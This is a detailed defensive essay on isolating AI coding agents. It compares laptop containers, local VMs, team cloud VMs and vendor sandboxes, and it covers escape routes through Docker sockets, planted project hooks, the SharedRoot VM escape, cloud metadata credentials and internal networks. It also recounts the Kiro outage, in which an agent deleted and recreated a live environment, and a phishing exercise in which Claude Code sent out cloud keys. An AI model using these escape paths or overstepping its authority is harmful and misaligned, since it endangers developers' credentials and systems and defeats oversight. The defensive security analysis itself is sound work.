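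Sandboxes and containers differ in what the agent can reach by default. A sandboxed process runs among the laptop's own files and services, and a policy decides which of them it may use. Antigravity's policy left open whatever its designers had forgotten to block. The policies of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI are stricter and start by denying everything, but *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) found that they still let the agent reach the Docker socket when network access was on. A container starts with its own nearly empty file system, and the developer adds folders and connections to it. The Docker socket is therefore a danger with a sandbox unless the sandbox blocks it, but with a container only if someone passes it in. Using a container does not change which programs later read the project's files, so the four findings about project files still apply in full.

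The risk depends partly on where the developer's editor runs. If it runs entirely on the laptop and opens the shared folder, its extensions act on the agent's files there. If its working parts run inside the container, as with dev containers, most of the extensions run there too, and so would a planted interpreter. But this setup adds the editor's own connections to the laptop. Attaching the editor to the container and removing those connections is probably safer, but only for developers prepared to do work like Demmel's.

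Some container tools deal with the problem by telling developers to avoid the folder. terok, which runs agents in containers, puts "dangerous" in the name of each task's folder. terok's *Shared Directories* tells users not to run code or even Git commands there from the host, because the agent could have rewritten the repository's hooks. It recommends exchanging work through a separate repository that the host controls. This is safer but less convenient, because the developer can no longer watch the files change in the usual editor.

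The vendors disagreed about how serious Pillar's findings were. Cursor fixed all those that affected it, and OpenAI fixed the command-approval flaw and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. Lisichkin reports three different responses to the Docker finding. Cursor rated it high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended but classed the report as informational, because Codex's current permissions deny access to such sockets unless the user allows it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Pillar's overview lists the finding as fixed, which is true of Cursor but not of Gemini CLI.

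Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity findings, which it considered hard to exploit, and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. An attacker would have to trick the developer, or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. This makes an attack on any given user less likely, but developers have to trust a repository to do much work in it, and some work on strangers' code every day, so the requirement does little to protect those most exposed. Pillar has a commercial interest because it sells a product that monitors what other programs do with an agent's files, but the fixes and the bounty are good evidence that the flaws were real.

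Three of the vulnerability reports that Anthropic received about Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 involved code that ran before the user had given consent. In the simplest case, a developer copied a repository to the laptop to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file contained an attacker's hook. Claude Code read the settings during start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook ran before the user could answer. Anthropic fixed all three vulnerabilities by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's configuration.

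If Claude Code runs only inside a container, such a hook runs there as well. The laptop is at risk when the developer opens the same folder with a second copy of Claude Code outside the container, perhaps to check the first copy's work. The trust prompt is only a partial defence, because an agent with write access can change the folder after the developer has approved it. Anthropic also warns that an agent rereads any hostile text in a file of standing instructions each time it starts. A confined agent could therefore influence an unconfined one days later without running anything outside its container.

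### Local VMs with access to the whole laptop

On a Mac or Windows laptop, the local VM should stop an agent that escapes its container. But the VM needs connections to the laptop, and two cases show how these can let an agent reach the laptop without any flaw in the hypervisor.

CVE-2025-9074, a Docker Desktop flaw fixed in August 2025, exposed Docker's control interface even to containers that had not been given the Docker socket. The Hacker News' *Container Escape Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the security researcher Felix Boulet found that any container could connect to the interface over Docker's internal network without authentication. A developer who had withheld the socket was therefore no better protected than one who had shared it. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

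Like Enhanced Container Isolation, the setting that exposes Docker's interface to other programs on the laptop made no difference to whether the flaw was present, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9074*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. In some Windows configurations, an attacker could also attach the laptop's drive to a container, with the same rights as the person running Docker Desktop. The only real fix was to update Docker Desktop to version 4.44.3.

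The other case, SharedRoot, concerns the version of Claude Cowork that runs code in a Linux VM on the user's computer. On 23 July 2026 the security firm Accomplish AI described how its researchers had connected one folder to a new session on a Mac and sent the agent a short message. The agent escaped the VM and read and changed files far outside that folder, with no permission prompt. It could reach anything the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

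SharedRoot depended on two weaknesses. A flaw in the VM's Linux kernel gave the agent administrator rights inside the VM. Such flaws are fairly common, and the damage would normally have been limited to the VM and the connected folder. But the VM also had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only the VM's administrator was supposed to be able to open, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The agent used this connection to reach the Mac without attacking the hypervisor. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) calls this broad file share the most consequential condition in the attack.

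Accomplish AI's account seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier description of Cowork's first version. Anthropic wrote that the VM received the user's chosen workspace and a folder of Claude's settings, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". The two accounts could both be correct if this limit applied to the ordinary user account that ran Claude's code but not to the VM's administrator, or if the design changed after the first version. Anthropic also said that only two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an attacker gained administrator rights inside it. If Accomplish AI is right, the limit on folders was not one of those two.

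Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* says that Anthropic classified the report as "informative" and issued no specific patch. Anthropic regarded the researchers' proposals for hardening the VM as additional layers of defence, according to SOCRadar. This view has some merit for the kernel flaw, a Linux bug that already had a fix in mid-June. It is less convincing for the file share, which was part of Cowork's own design. A user who connects one folder reasonably expects the others to stay inaccessible.

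The practical harm so far is uncertain. Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users may have been vulnerable, but SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks. The researchers demonstrated the escape on their own Mac and did not establish whether it works on Windows.

Docker Desktop has a similar weakness. Lisichkin found that a container with full privileges inside Docker's VM could read and write the user's entire home folder, even though the agent's sandbox allowed writing only in the project and temporary folders. The limit on which folders a container can open therefore holds only while the container lacks those privileges. An attacker who gains control of the local VM may already be able to reach the laptop's files. If so, the extra barrier that Mac and Windows users have over Linux users protects them much less than it seems to.

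### From a remote host back to the laptop

A remote machine has no access to the laptop's folders, Docker socket or local VM unless someone connects them. But the developer still wants the agent's work, often to edit or test it on the laptop.

Developers usually get the agent's work by pulling its branch with Git. This transfers less than a shared folder does, because Git copies the branch's files but not the source repository's Git hooks or local configuration. Two of Pillar's four findings about project files concern editor tasks and agent hooks, which teams often keep in the repository. The other two concern a Python environment, which projects usually keep out of Git, and Git's own metadata. A branch can therefore carry some of these attacks but not all, and it can also carry hostile code in the program, its tests or its build scripts.

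A branch also gives the developer time to review the changes. Cohen and colleagues point out that on a laptop, a local program can pick up a file microseconds after the agent writes it, with nothing monitoring the exchange. Changes on a remote machine stay there until someone fetches them, and a developer can read them on GitHub's website without running anything. However, some people review a change by copying the repository to the laptop and starting their usual tools there, and the hook in Claude Code's settings ran in that situation. The delay helps only if the developer reads the changes, including the dull configuration files, before starting those tools.

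Some developers skip the pull and connect their editor directly to the remote machine, for example with VS Code's Remote-SSH extension. Microsoft warns that a compromised remote machine could use this connection to run code on the developer's own machine. It tells users to connect only to secure machines that they trust and whose owners they trust. A team's VM meets the ownership condition, but it is harder to call secure if an agent on it spends all day reading material from strangers. Calif's *Vibe Hacking* describes how a security team found a route from a development server into an internal network because a developer was working on the server through Cursor, which inherits the extension from VS Code.

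Connecting the editor this way keeps most of the file handling off the laptop. According to Microsoft's *Use the Remote*, most extensions run on the remote machine, while those that affect the editor's appearance run locally. So a file that the agent plants for an extension to run will usually run on the VM. But if the agent is in a container and the editor's remote part is outside it, running the file gets the attacker out of the container. The attacker may then be able to use the editor's connection to reach the laptop.

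Forwarding an SSH agent to a remote machine gives away the same authority as forwarding it into a local container, and more people may be able to use it. bernat.ch's *Safer SSH agent forwarding* quotes the manual's warning that users who can bypass file permissions on the remote machine can reach the forwarded connection. OpenSSH's *ssh-agent* adds that another process run by the same user can also easily abuse it. On a team's VM, the connection could be exposed to a coding agent that has escaped its container, or to a colleague's compromised account. Forwarding lets an attacker log in elsewhere as the laptop's owner, but not run code on the laptop. It is off by default, and a vendor's session sandbox with a credential proxy removes the most common reason for turning it on, access to the code repository.

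Claude Cowork now gives agents in the cloud a deliberate connection to a user's laptop. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions run on Anthropic's servers by default. Local sessions remain only for existing desktop installations, and on the individual Pro and Max plans only for tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026. A cloud session that needs a local file sends a request through Anthropic to the Claude app on the user's computer. The app gives access only to folders the user has connected, and the system checks each request against the user's permissions. If the app is offline, the session cannot reach the computer.

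This is a much better design than the one behind SharedRoot. Administrator rights in the cloud sandbox would not give an attacker access to the rest of the laptop's files, because the laptop's file system is not attached to the sandbox. To reach those files, the attacker would need a flaw in the app or in the permission checks. But the connection can give the agent access to more than files, including the user's browser and, unless an administrator disables them, other tools installed on the laptop. Organisations can also let their members run sessions without approving each request. If a connected folder contains a software project, the agent can still write files there that the laptop's own tools will later act on.

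| Path to the laptop | Container on the laptop | Agent on a remote host |
|---|---|---|
| Shared project folder | Usually open | Closed, unless the user connects a folder through an app |
| Laptop's Docker socket | Open if shared | Closed |
| Laptop's files through a local VM | Open in some products | Closed |
| Editor connection | Open if the editor attaches to the container | Open if the editor attaches to the remote machine |
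| Forwarded SSH agent | Open if the developer or editor forwards it | Open if the developer forwards it |
| Agent's code, opened or run on the laptop | Open | Open |

How much a developer gains by moving the coding agent to a remote host therefore depends on how they work with it afterwards. If they follow a vendor's session in a browser and read the changes before pulling them, the agent can affect the laptop only through the code itself. A developer who attaches an editor to a team's VM, forwards an SSH agent to it and runs each new branch locally still closes the paths through folders and sockets, but a compromised VM could run code on their laptop and use their keys.

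## What does an attacker find on each host?

A laptop usually holds more kinds of valuable material than a remote machine, because its owner also uses it for email, banking and other projects. A team's remote VM holds less, but it may have a cloud identity that gives an attacker more power than everything on the laptop would. A vendor's session sandbox holds the least, although the vendor keeps some of the developer's material elsewhere.

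### An inventory

The table shows what each machine typically holds. On a Mac or Windows laptop, an attacker who reaches only the local VM should find little of this, unless the VM has access to the whole disk, as in SharedRoot.

| Item | Laptop | Team's remote VM | Vendor's session sandbox | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud keys in files | Often | If someone copied them there | If the user adds them | Whatever the developer may do in the company's cloud account |
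| The machine's own cloud identity | No | Often | Out of reach in Anthropic's products | Whatever the VM's role allows |
| SSH keys | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Every server and code repository that accepts them |
| Deploy keys (SSH keys for one repository) | Rarely | Often | Not needed with a credential proxy | One repository, sometimes with the right to change it |
| Package-publishing tokens | If the developer publishes packages | If the team publishes from this VM | If the user adds them | New releases of those packages, which other people then install |
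| Environment variables and settings files | Often | Often | If the user adds them | The project's databases and outside services |
| The agent's own API key or login | Yes | Yes | A short-lived token for the session | Use of the model at the owner's expense |
| Browser sessions | Yes | No | No | Websites where the developer is logged in |
| Password store | Often | Rarely | No | Most of the developer's accounts, once unlocked |
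| Repositories | The current project and many unrelated ones | The team's projects | The session's own | Source code, and any secrets left in it |
| Personal files | Yes | No | No | Private information, useful for fraud or blackmail |
| Other people's work | Rarely | Often | No | Colleagues' code, sessions and credentials |

An attacker can use some of these more easily than others. A key in a plain text file works as soon as the attacker has a copy, and Anthropic points out that one of Git's credential files stores passwords and tokens this way. A stolen browser session cookie is nearly as easy to use, because it lets the attacker into a website as a user who has already logged in, often without the password or second factor. A password manager encrypts its store, so the attacker needs the master password or has to wait until the owner unlocks it.

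An agent can read some secrets without leaving its container. Anthropic names ten kinds of credential file that developers should remove or clean before sharing a code folder with an agent, even read-only. Several of them, such as settings files with database passwords, package-registry tokens and private keys, are often in the project folder itself. Remote machines have an advantage here, because a fresh copy from GitHub usually lacks these files, which developers try to keep out of Git. But the application may not run without its settings file, and then somebody copies the file to the VM.

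The agent's own API key can give an attacker more access than the table suggests. Claude Managed Agents, which runs customers' agents in Anthropic's cloud, lets customers store credentials in a vault that the agent cannot read. But according to Pluto Security, which examined the service in April 2026, Anthropic warns in its documentation that anyone with API access to a workspace can use that workspace's vaults. An attacker with a key to the workspace could therefore use the stored credentials without seeing them.

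### Anthropic's phishing exercise

The February 2026 phishing exercise targeted a file of an employee's cloud keys, and Claude Code sent it out in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect because the request came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would also have sent the file.

Anthropic concludes that only the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials file out of reach. It reports no attempts with either defence in place, so the exercise did not measure how well they work. That matters less for the file, because an agent in a container without access to the employee's home folder can't read it, however persuasive the prompt. The results show that a developer shouldn't count on the model to protect a file it can read, but they don't show how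 often phishing works in general, because all 25 attempts used the same prompt.

A laptop owner can get this protection without moving the agent to a remote machine, by sharing only the project folder with it. On a team's cloud VM, removing every credentials file may not keep credentials safe, because a program running there can often request them.

### How a VM gives out its identity

Programs on a cloud VM often need to use other cloud services, for example to read files from storage. Cloud providers let a team attach an identity to the VM so that nobody has to store a permanent key on it. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, this identity is a role with a list of permissions. Programs on the VM can request temporary credentials for the role from the metadata service, which also provides information about the machine.

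With the current version of AWS's metadata service, a program requests a session token, then uses it to get the role's credentials. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that the program then has all the permissions the team gave the role. AWS's command-line tool does this automatically, so even a non-malicious agent may use the VM's role by running an ordinary AWS command, although nobody gave it a key.

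AWS replaces the credentials before they expire, so an attacker who stays on the VM can keep collecting new ones. The credentials also work from other machines until they expire. *Unsecured Credentials*, an entry in AWS's threat catalogue, notes that anyone who can access the VM can use the service.

A VM with a broad cloud role can give an attacker more access than everything on a laptop. A stolen SSH key opens the servers that accept it, while a role with administrator rights over a company's cloud account lets an attacker read its databases, delete its backups and create new users. Some developers keep equally powerful cloud keys on their laptops, and then the laptop is at least as dangerous. A VM with no role has no role credentials to steal.

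Teams can give an agent a broad role without deciding that it needs one. Google Cloud allows only one service account, its equivalent of a role, on each VM. If the agent shares a VM with a program that deploys the company's website, the service account needs permission to deploy the site, and the agent may be able to use that permission too.

Google's default settings can also cause this. A new VM normally gets a default service account, and in some organisations that account automatically receives the Editor role, which allows it to change most things in the project. Google strongly recommends turning off this automatic grant. It is off by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024, but older ones may still have it.

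A second setting on Google's VMs, access scopes, reduces the danger. The default scopes let programs that use Google's standard tools read from storage and write logs, but block most of the changes that the Editor role would allow. However, Google now describes scopes as a legacy method and recommends opening them fully and controlling access through roles. If a team opens the scopes but forgets to replace the Editor role, it removes the main limit on what an agent can do. The agent doesn't need to request specific scopes, because Google's metadata server by default gives a program a token with all the scopes set for the VM's service account.

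### Settings that limit the metadata service

Teams on AWS can reduce the role's permissions, restrict access to the metadata service, or both. The table compares the main options by whether they still work after the agent escapes its container.

| Setting | Agent inside its container | Attacker with administrator rights on the VM |
|---|---|---|
| No role, or a narrow one | Little or nothing to gain | Little or nothing to gain |
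| Metadata service off | No access | No access, unless other credentials allow the attacker to turn it on |
| Version 2 required | Little protection alone | Little protection |
| Version 2 required, with a hop limit of 1 | Usually no access from Docker's standard network | No protection |
| Local firewall rule | No access if the rule covers the container | The attacker can remove the rule |

Version 2 of the service requires a session token. It was a response to four types of vulnerability that might let an attacker reach the service, such as a flaw that lets an outsider trick a web server into fetching an address for them. Such an attacker often can't make the request that starts a session. But a coding agent can run any command, so it can start a session as easily as any other program.

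The hop limit is more useful against an agent. It sets how many network steps, from 1 to 64, the reply carrying the session token may take. A container on Docker's standard network is one step further from the service than the VM itself, so a limit of 1 should stop the token from reaching the container. But AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* warns that a limit of 1 can cause problems for containers. A VM image marked as requiring version 2 sets the limit to 2 by default, which leaves the service within a container's reach.

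The hop limit also has two gaps. It applies only to the reply that carries the token. Version 1 requests need no token, so a VM that still accepts them can give credentials to a container whatever the limit. A container that uses the VM's own network connection is also no further away than the VM's other programs, so the limit does not stop it either. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025), a guide to closing such gaps in AWS's container service, concludes that teams must block containers from the VM's metadata service.

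A firewall on the VM can limit access to the instance metadata service. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* suggests allowing only a named user account to reach the service, so that software installed later has no access by default. On Linux, these rules are lost when the machine restarts unless the team makes them persistent. For containers on Docker's standard network, AWS recommends blocking traffic from that network. For containers on the host's own network, AWS says its container service cannot prevent access, because the program that manages the containers uses the same network and needs the metadata service.

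Companies can set defaults for the instance metadata service across a whole AWS account, but these apply only to new VMs, and the person who starts a VM can override them. Companies can also use a stricter policy to block the launch of any VM that doesn't require version 2 of the service or that allows too many network hops. This is worth the effort for a company with many teams, since one forgotten VM with a broad role may be enough for an attacker.

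Anthropic blocks access to the metadata service from outside the sandbox. It states that cloud sessions of Claude Cowork can't reach metadata addresses, and Pluto Security found the same when it tested Managed Agents. Its connection attempt left the container but got no reply. Pluto Security attributes this to a filter on the surrounding network, which code inside the container can't switch off. A team can get similar protection on its own VM only by giving the VM no role or turning the service off, because any other block would have to be enforced on the machine the team is trying to contain.

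### The Kiro outage at AWS

An agent with enough authority can do serious damage without stealing anything. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and a customer-facing service went down. Four people familiar with the events told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

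Amazon disputes the newspaper's interpretation. It attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts.

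The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere within Amazon. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents Amazon prepared for a meeting originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that this reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

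Both accounts describe an agent acting with more authority than it should have had, and this agreement is more useful than their dispute for choosing between a laptop and a remote host. Amazon, GeekWire and The Decoder don't identify the machine Kiro was running on, but it would make little difference, because an agent with the same role could have deleted the same environment from an engineer's laptop, a shared VM or a perfectly isolated sandbox. Amazon is right that a person with this role could have made the same mistake, but that is a good reason to give an agent a narrower role than the engineer's.

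Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. In RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), Greenamyre, a product manager at AWS, discusses labels on AWS requests that distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. A company could use them to let an engineer delete a database but stop the engineer's agent from doing so. The interview also recommends letting agents work unsupervised in separate development accounts. If such an account has no access to live systems, a mistake there could destroy the agent's work but not the service that customers use.

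Many tasks need less authority than agents receive. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in the systems behind Kiro. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put controls on the rest. A coding agent has to write much more, but mostly to its own copy of the code, and it rarely needs to change a live database. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion in December, though it wouldn't stop an agent from leaking what it can read.

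### What the provider holds

Moving the agent off the laptop puts the developer's source code on somebody else's machines. With a team's VM, the cloud provider stores the disk and the team controls most of what happens on the VM. With a vendor's session sandbox, the vendor also runs the agent and keeps a record of its work.

With Claude Cowork, for example, Anthropic saves cloud sessions and their files to the user's account, and its servers process any local file that the agent opens through the desktop app. Anthropic separates stored records by organisation and account, and keeps the machines that run the sessions apart from its corporate, research and model-training systems. It also says it doesn't train Claude on the conversation data of its Team and Enterprise customers. These measures limit who should see the material, but the customer has to trust Anthropic to apply them correctly.

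In Managed Agents, according to Pluto Security, Anthropic keeps a log of every user message, tool call and result outside the container, so the log can outlast the sandbox. If the agent displays a file of passwords while looking for a bug, the passwords may end up in the log. Archiving a session removes secrets but preserves the log, while deleting the session erases the log permanently. Anthropic also decrypts and inspects the sandbox's outgoing traffic, so it can see any key a developer has written directly into a request.

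A log of this kind is also useful after an attack, because code in the sandbox can't alter it. On a laptop, an attacker who gains control of the machine may be able to delete the evidence. But a company loses some visibility when it moves agents to the cloud, because the security software on its laptops can't monitor a cloud session. That software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's local VM either, so running an agent locally doesn't always avoid the problem. Anthropic offers companies activity logs instead, which help investigators but don't replace live monitoring.

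Moving an agent to a vendor's host changes less for developers who already use a hosted model. Even on a laptop, the agent sends the model provider the files it reads and the output of its commands as part of the prompt. Many companies also keep their code on GitHub. A hosted session adds a full copy of the repository, a place where the code runs, and a longer record of the work. But if a company runs its own model and keeps its code on its own servers, using a vendor's sandbox would put that code outside its control for the first time.

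An attacker who compromises the laptop may also be able to read saved remote sessions and the code in them, because the developer is usually logged in to the vendor's website in the laptop's browser. Anthropic lets organisations require a trusted device and a recent sign-in for cloud sessions of Cowork. This makes a stolen cookie less useful on another machine, but probably does little against an attacker who is using the developer's own laptop.

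## Which other machines can the agent enter from each place?

An agent on a laptop can usually reach any machine the laptop's owner can, from a home printer to the employer's internal systems. An agent on a team's remote VM isn't on anyone's home network, but it can often reach the team's databases and build systems. An agent in a vendor's session sandbox can reach the fewest private machines, if the vendor blocks private addresses and the customer doesn't connect the sandbox to a private network.

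Lateral movement requires a network connection to the other machine and either a working credential, a flaw in that machine or a service that requires no password. The connection matters a great deal in practice, because people who set up a service on a private network often assume that no stranger can reach it, so they skip the password or put off updates.

### The network around a laptop

Docker containers can open outgoing connections by default, according to Docker's *Networking overview*. Nuvotex's hardening guide, *Docker*, notes that they can reach the local network as well as the internet, like any other program on the machine.

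The nearest targets are on the laptop itself, where developers often run a test database or a half-finished web application with a trivial password or none. Many such services listen only on localhost, an address that works only from the same machine. A container has its own localhost, so on Linux an agent inside one can't directly contact a service that listens only on the laptop's localhost. It can usually contact a service that listens on all of the laptop's addresses, because one of those addresses is on the container's network. Docker Desktop removes much of this distinction by giving containers a hostname they can use to contact services on the laptop.

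The developer's other containers may be even easier to reach. Containers on Docker's default network can connect to one another without restriction, so an agent working on one project may be able to contact another project's database.

An agent running on a laptop may also be able to reach other devices on the local network. At home, these might be the router, a storage drive, a camera and other people's computers, some of which nobody has updated for years. In an office, they might be file servers and colleagues' laptops. Because laptops move between networks, a container started at home in the evening may be on the office network the next morning without any change to its settings.

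Company systems are the most valuable targets, and an agent in a Docker Desktop container may be able to reach them because the container shares the user's VPN connection. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that on Linux, a container's outgoing traffic carries the laptop's IP address. A company service that identifies trusted machines by IP address therefore can't distinguish the agent's traffic from the developer's.

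Many companies now use a web sign-in instead of a VPN. An agent in a container can reach the login page but can't get past it, because it has no signed-in session. If the agent escapes to the laptop, or if the developer lets it control the browser, it can use the developer's signed-in session, which can be as useful to an attacker as a VPN connection.

An agent whose code runs in a local VM may still make some connections from outside it. According to Anthropic, in local sessions of Claude Cowork, the VM filters traffic from shell commands and code that Claude writes, but web fetches run directly on the user's device. The app's permission rules, not the VM, limit where those fetches can go.

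### The network around a remote VM

Teams usually put their VMs in a private cloud network, where outsiders can't contact the machines directly. An agent there can't reach home or office printers, but it may share that network with the machines that run the company's products.

Databases are obvious targets because they hold customers' data. A build system, which turns source code into finished software, often has credentials for publishing that software. Companies that run many containers also have an orchestration service, such as Kubernetes, which controls a cluster of machines. An attacker with administrator rights over this service can run code on any machine in the cluster without breaking into each one.

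Passwords normally protect these services, but an agent may already have some of the passwords. A coding agent often needs to run the application against a test database, so someone gives it the login details. If the live database is on the same network and uses the same password, a firewall rule may be the only thing that stops the agent from connecting to it.

A laptop on a VPN may also be able to contact these systems, so moving an agent to a team's VM doesn't always give it more access to them. But the VPN connection ends when the developer closes the laptop, while the VM stays connected all night, when nobody is likely to notice an agent trying one address after another. However, a team can put the agent's VM on a network with nothing else in it. Few people would remove every other device from their home network, but a guest network on the router provides fairly similar isolation.

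### What network settings change

| Measure | What it cuts off | What the agent may still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Docker network | Other projects' containers, except for ports they publish | Open services on the host, the local network, the VPN and the internet |
| Docker network marked "internal" | The local network, the VPN and the internet | Containers on the same network, and host services that listen on all addresses |
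| No network | All network connections | Only what the developer passes in, such as a socket |
| Blocking private addresses | Most home, office and private cloud machines | The internet, including company systems with public addresses |
| Cloud subnet with firewall rules | Every neighbour that the rules don't allow | Whatever the rules allow |

A separate Docker network is a good way to keep two projects apart, but it doesn't stop the agent from reaching the printer or the company's servers. The "internal" setting blocks that access too. However, Docker's documentation shows that the host normally keeps an address on an internal network, so the agent can still contact some of the host's services. A stricter mode called "isolated" removes that address. In Docker's "host" mode, the container shares the host's network connection and has none of these protections.

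Blocking private addresses suits coding agents well because they need the internet much more often than they need other machines on the internal network. Internal networks mostly use a few reserved address ranges, so a handful of rules can cover nearly all of them. Seznam's *Network Isolation* describes this approach in jailoc, a tool that runs a coding agent in a container. Jailoc blocks the ranges used by home routers, offices and private cloud networks, the range that contains cloud metadata services, and a range that some VPNs use. It leaves the whole public internet open, and the owner can make an exception for a single internal service.

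jailoc has two gaps that other tools of this kind may share. It always leaves the host's address on the container's network open, because name lookups and Docker's own networking depend on it, so some services on the laptop probably remain within reach. The other gap is more serious. jailoc gives the agent a separate copy of Docker, and the blocking rules don't apply to containers that the agent starts with it. Seznam describes this as a deliberate trade-off. But a hostile agent could simply start a second container and try the internal network from there. Unless the owner restricts that copy of Docker as well, the rules mainly prevent accidents.

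Docker Sandboxes avoids this problem by filtering traffic on the laptop, outside the microVM, so the filter also covers any containers the agent creates. Docker tightened the default rules during 2026. In the spring, according to Docker's *Network policies*, a new sandbox could reach the internet but not private addresses or the laptop's localhost. A developer who wanted the agent to use a service on the laptop had to allow it explicitly, with its port number. The filter also checked the IP address behind each name, so giving an internal machine an innocent-looking name didn't get around the block. By July, according to *Default security posture*, every destination needed an explicit rule. *Isolation layers* adds that sandboxes can't communicate directly with one another or share a network with the laptop. A laptop can therefore isolate an agent from its surroundings about as well as many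 remote hosts do.

Two of the product's convenience features weaken this isolation. MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools. Docker runs local ones on the laptop, outside the microVM, and advises users to treat them as trusted. These servers can contact anything the laptop can, so an agent may reach an internal system through one. Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent into the sandbox by default. If the network rules allow SSH connections to a server that accepts the developer's key, the coding agent can log in there as the developer.

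For remote machines, Anthropic recommends a private subnet with no internet gateway, and cloud firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic except to a proxy. The firewall rules do more than the subnet to keep the agent from reaching other machines, because cloud networks normally carry traffic between subnets. Without them, an agent in its own subnet may still be able to contact a database in another.

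A cloud firewall is also harder for an attacker to change than rules on the host. Docker reserves a place in the Linux firewall for the owner's rules, which can stop a container from contacting the local network. But an attacker with administrator rights on the machine can remove them, as well as the local rules that protect the metadata service. The attacker can change the cloud provider's firewall only if the VM's cloud role allows it.

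Anthropic documents strict limits on what Claude Cowork's cloud sessions can reach. According to Anthropic, the sandbox can't reach private, internal, link-local or cloud metadata addresses (link-local addresses work only between machines on the same network segment), or Anthropic's own internal systems. All traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which code inside can't reconfigure or bypass. Enterprise customers' sessions have no network access unless an administrator allows it. Anthropic concludes that nobody can use the sandbox to get into a customer's network.

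That conclusion is convincing for direct network connections, but the agent has other ways to act on a company's systems. Anthropic's servers can call outside services on the agent's behalf through connectors, which the user sets up. A session can also use the browser on the user's laptop through the Claude app. If that browser is on the company's VPN or signed in to an internal website, the agent may be able to use the site even though its sandbox can't contact it. A company that wants the full benefit of the design has to limit these connections too.

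Docker's cloud sandboxes are less strict by default. According to Docker, they allow outgoing connections to any host unless the customer changes the settings. A developer who moves an agent from Docker's local product to its cloud product takes it off the home network but may also lose the stricter traffic rules.

Few studies help compare these measures. Only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey is mainly about controlling agents' network traffic, and researchers have almost never compared different isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Most of what is known comes from vendors' documentation and incidents.

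### Who can contact the agent's machine

Strangers on the internet can rarely start a connection to a laptop. A home router shares one public address among all the household's devices and blocks unsolicited incoming connections unless the owner sets up an exception. Office firewalls usually block them too.

People on the same local network have a better chance of reaching the container, especially if the developer publishes a port. Docker blocks incoming connections to a container by default, so a developer who wants to see the agent's web application in a browser has to publish a port for it. By default, Docker publishes the port on all of the laptop's addresses, which its documentation calls "insecure". This exposes the application to the household when the developer is at home, and may expose it to other customers in a café. The developer can prevent this by publishing the port only on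 localhost, although in versions of Docker before 28.0.0, other machines on the local network could reach even those ports.

The same default is more dangerous on a cloud VM. If the VM has a public address and the cloud firewall allows the port, anyone on the internet can open the application. Attackers constantly scan for open ports, so they may find an application the agent has just written before anyone has reviewed it.

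Users also need a way into a remote host, such as SSH, an editor that runs in the browser, or a preview port for the application. Strangers can attack any of these if they can connect to it. A team can reduce the risk by accepting connections only from its VPN or by requiring visitors to sign in before their requests reach the VM. Daytona, a company that rents out sandboxes, takes the second approach for previews. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how customers can reach a running Daytona sandbox over SSH or through a preview address that requires authentication. An outsider must then get past the provider's login system before reaching the agent's unfinished code.

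Another solution is to open no incoming ports. A program inside the private network opens a lasting connection to an outside service, which sends requests back along it. Firewalls generally allow this because the first message came from inside. Anthropic uses such a tunnel to let Managed Agents work with a company's internal databases and ticketing systems. The company installs a small gateway that makes a single outgoing connection, so it doesn't need a public address or a new firewall rule for incoming traffic.

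An outbound-only tunnel blocks outsiders while giving the agent access to tools the company has chosen to expose. An attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection can misuse all of those tools. This is still better than giving the agent a VPN connection, which would open a whole network to it. Some providers offer broader links. Vercel can connect its sandboxes directly to a customer's private cloud network, which is useful for testing against internal systems but lets the agent reach some machines that a vendor's sandbox would otherwise keep out of reach.

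Closed ports also do little against hostile code that is already running. A malicious package in a container can fetch instructions from its author's server, and the home router will let the reply through because the laptop opened the connection. The laptop's lower inbound exposure therefore helps mainly against attacks that begin outside the machine, but most of the attacks that matter for coding agents begin inside it.

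### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

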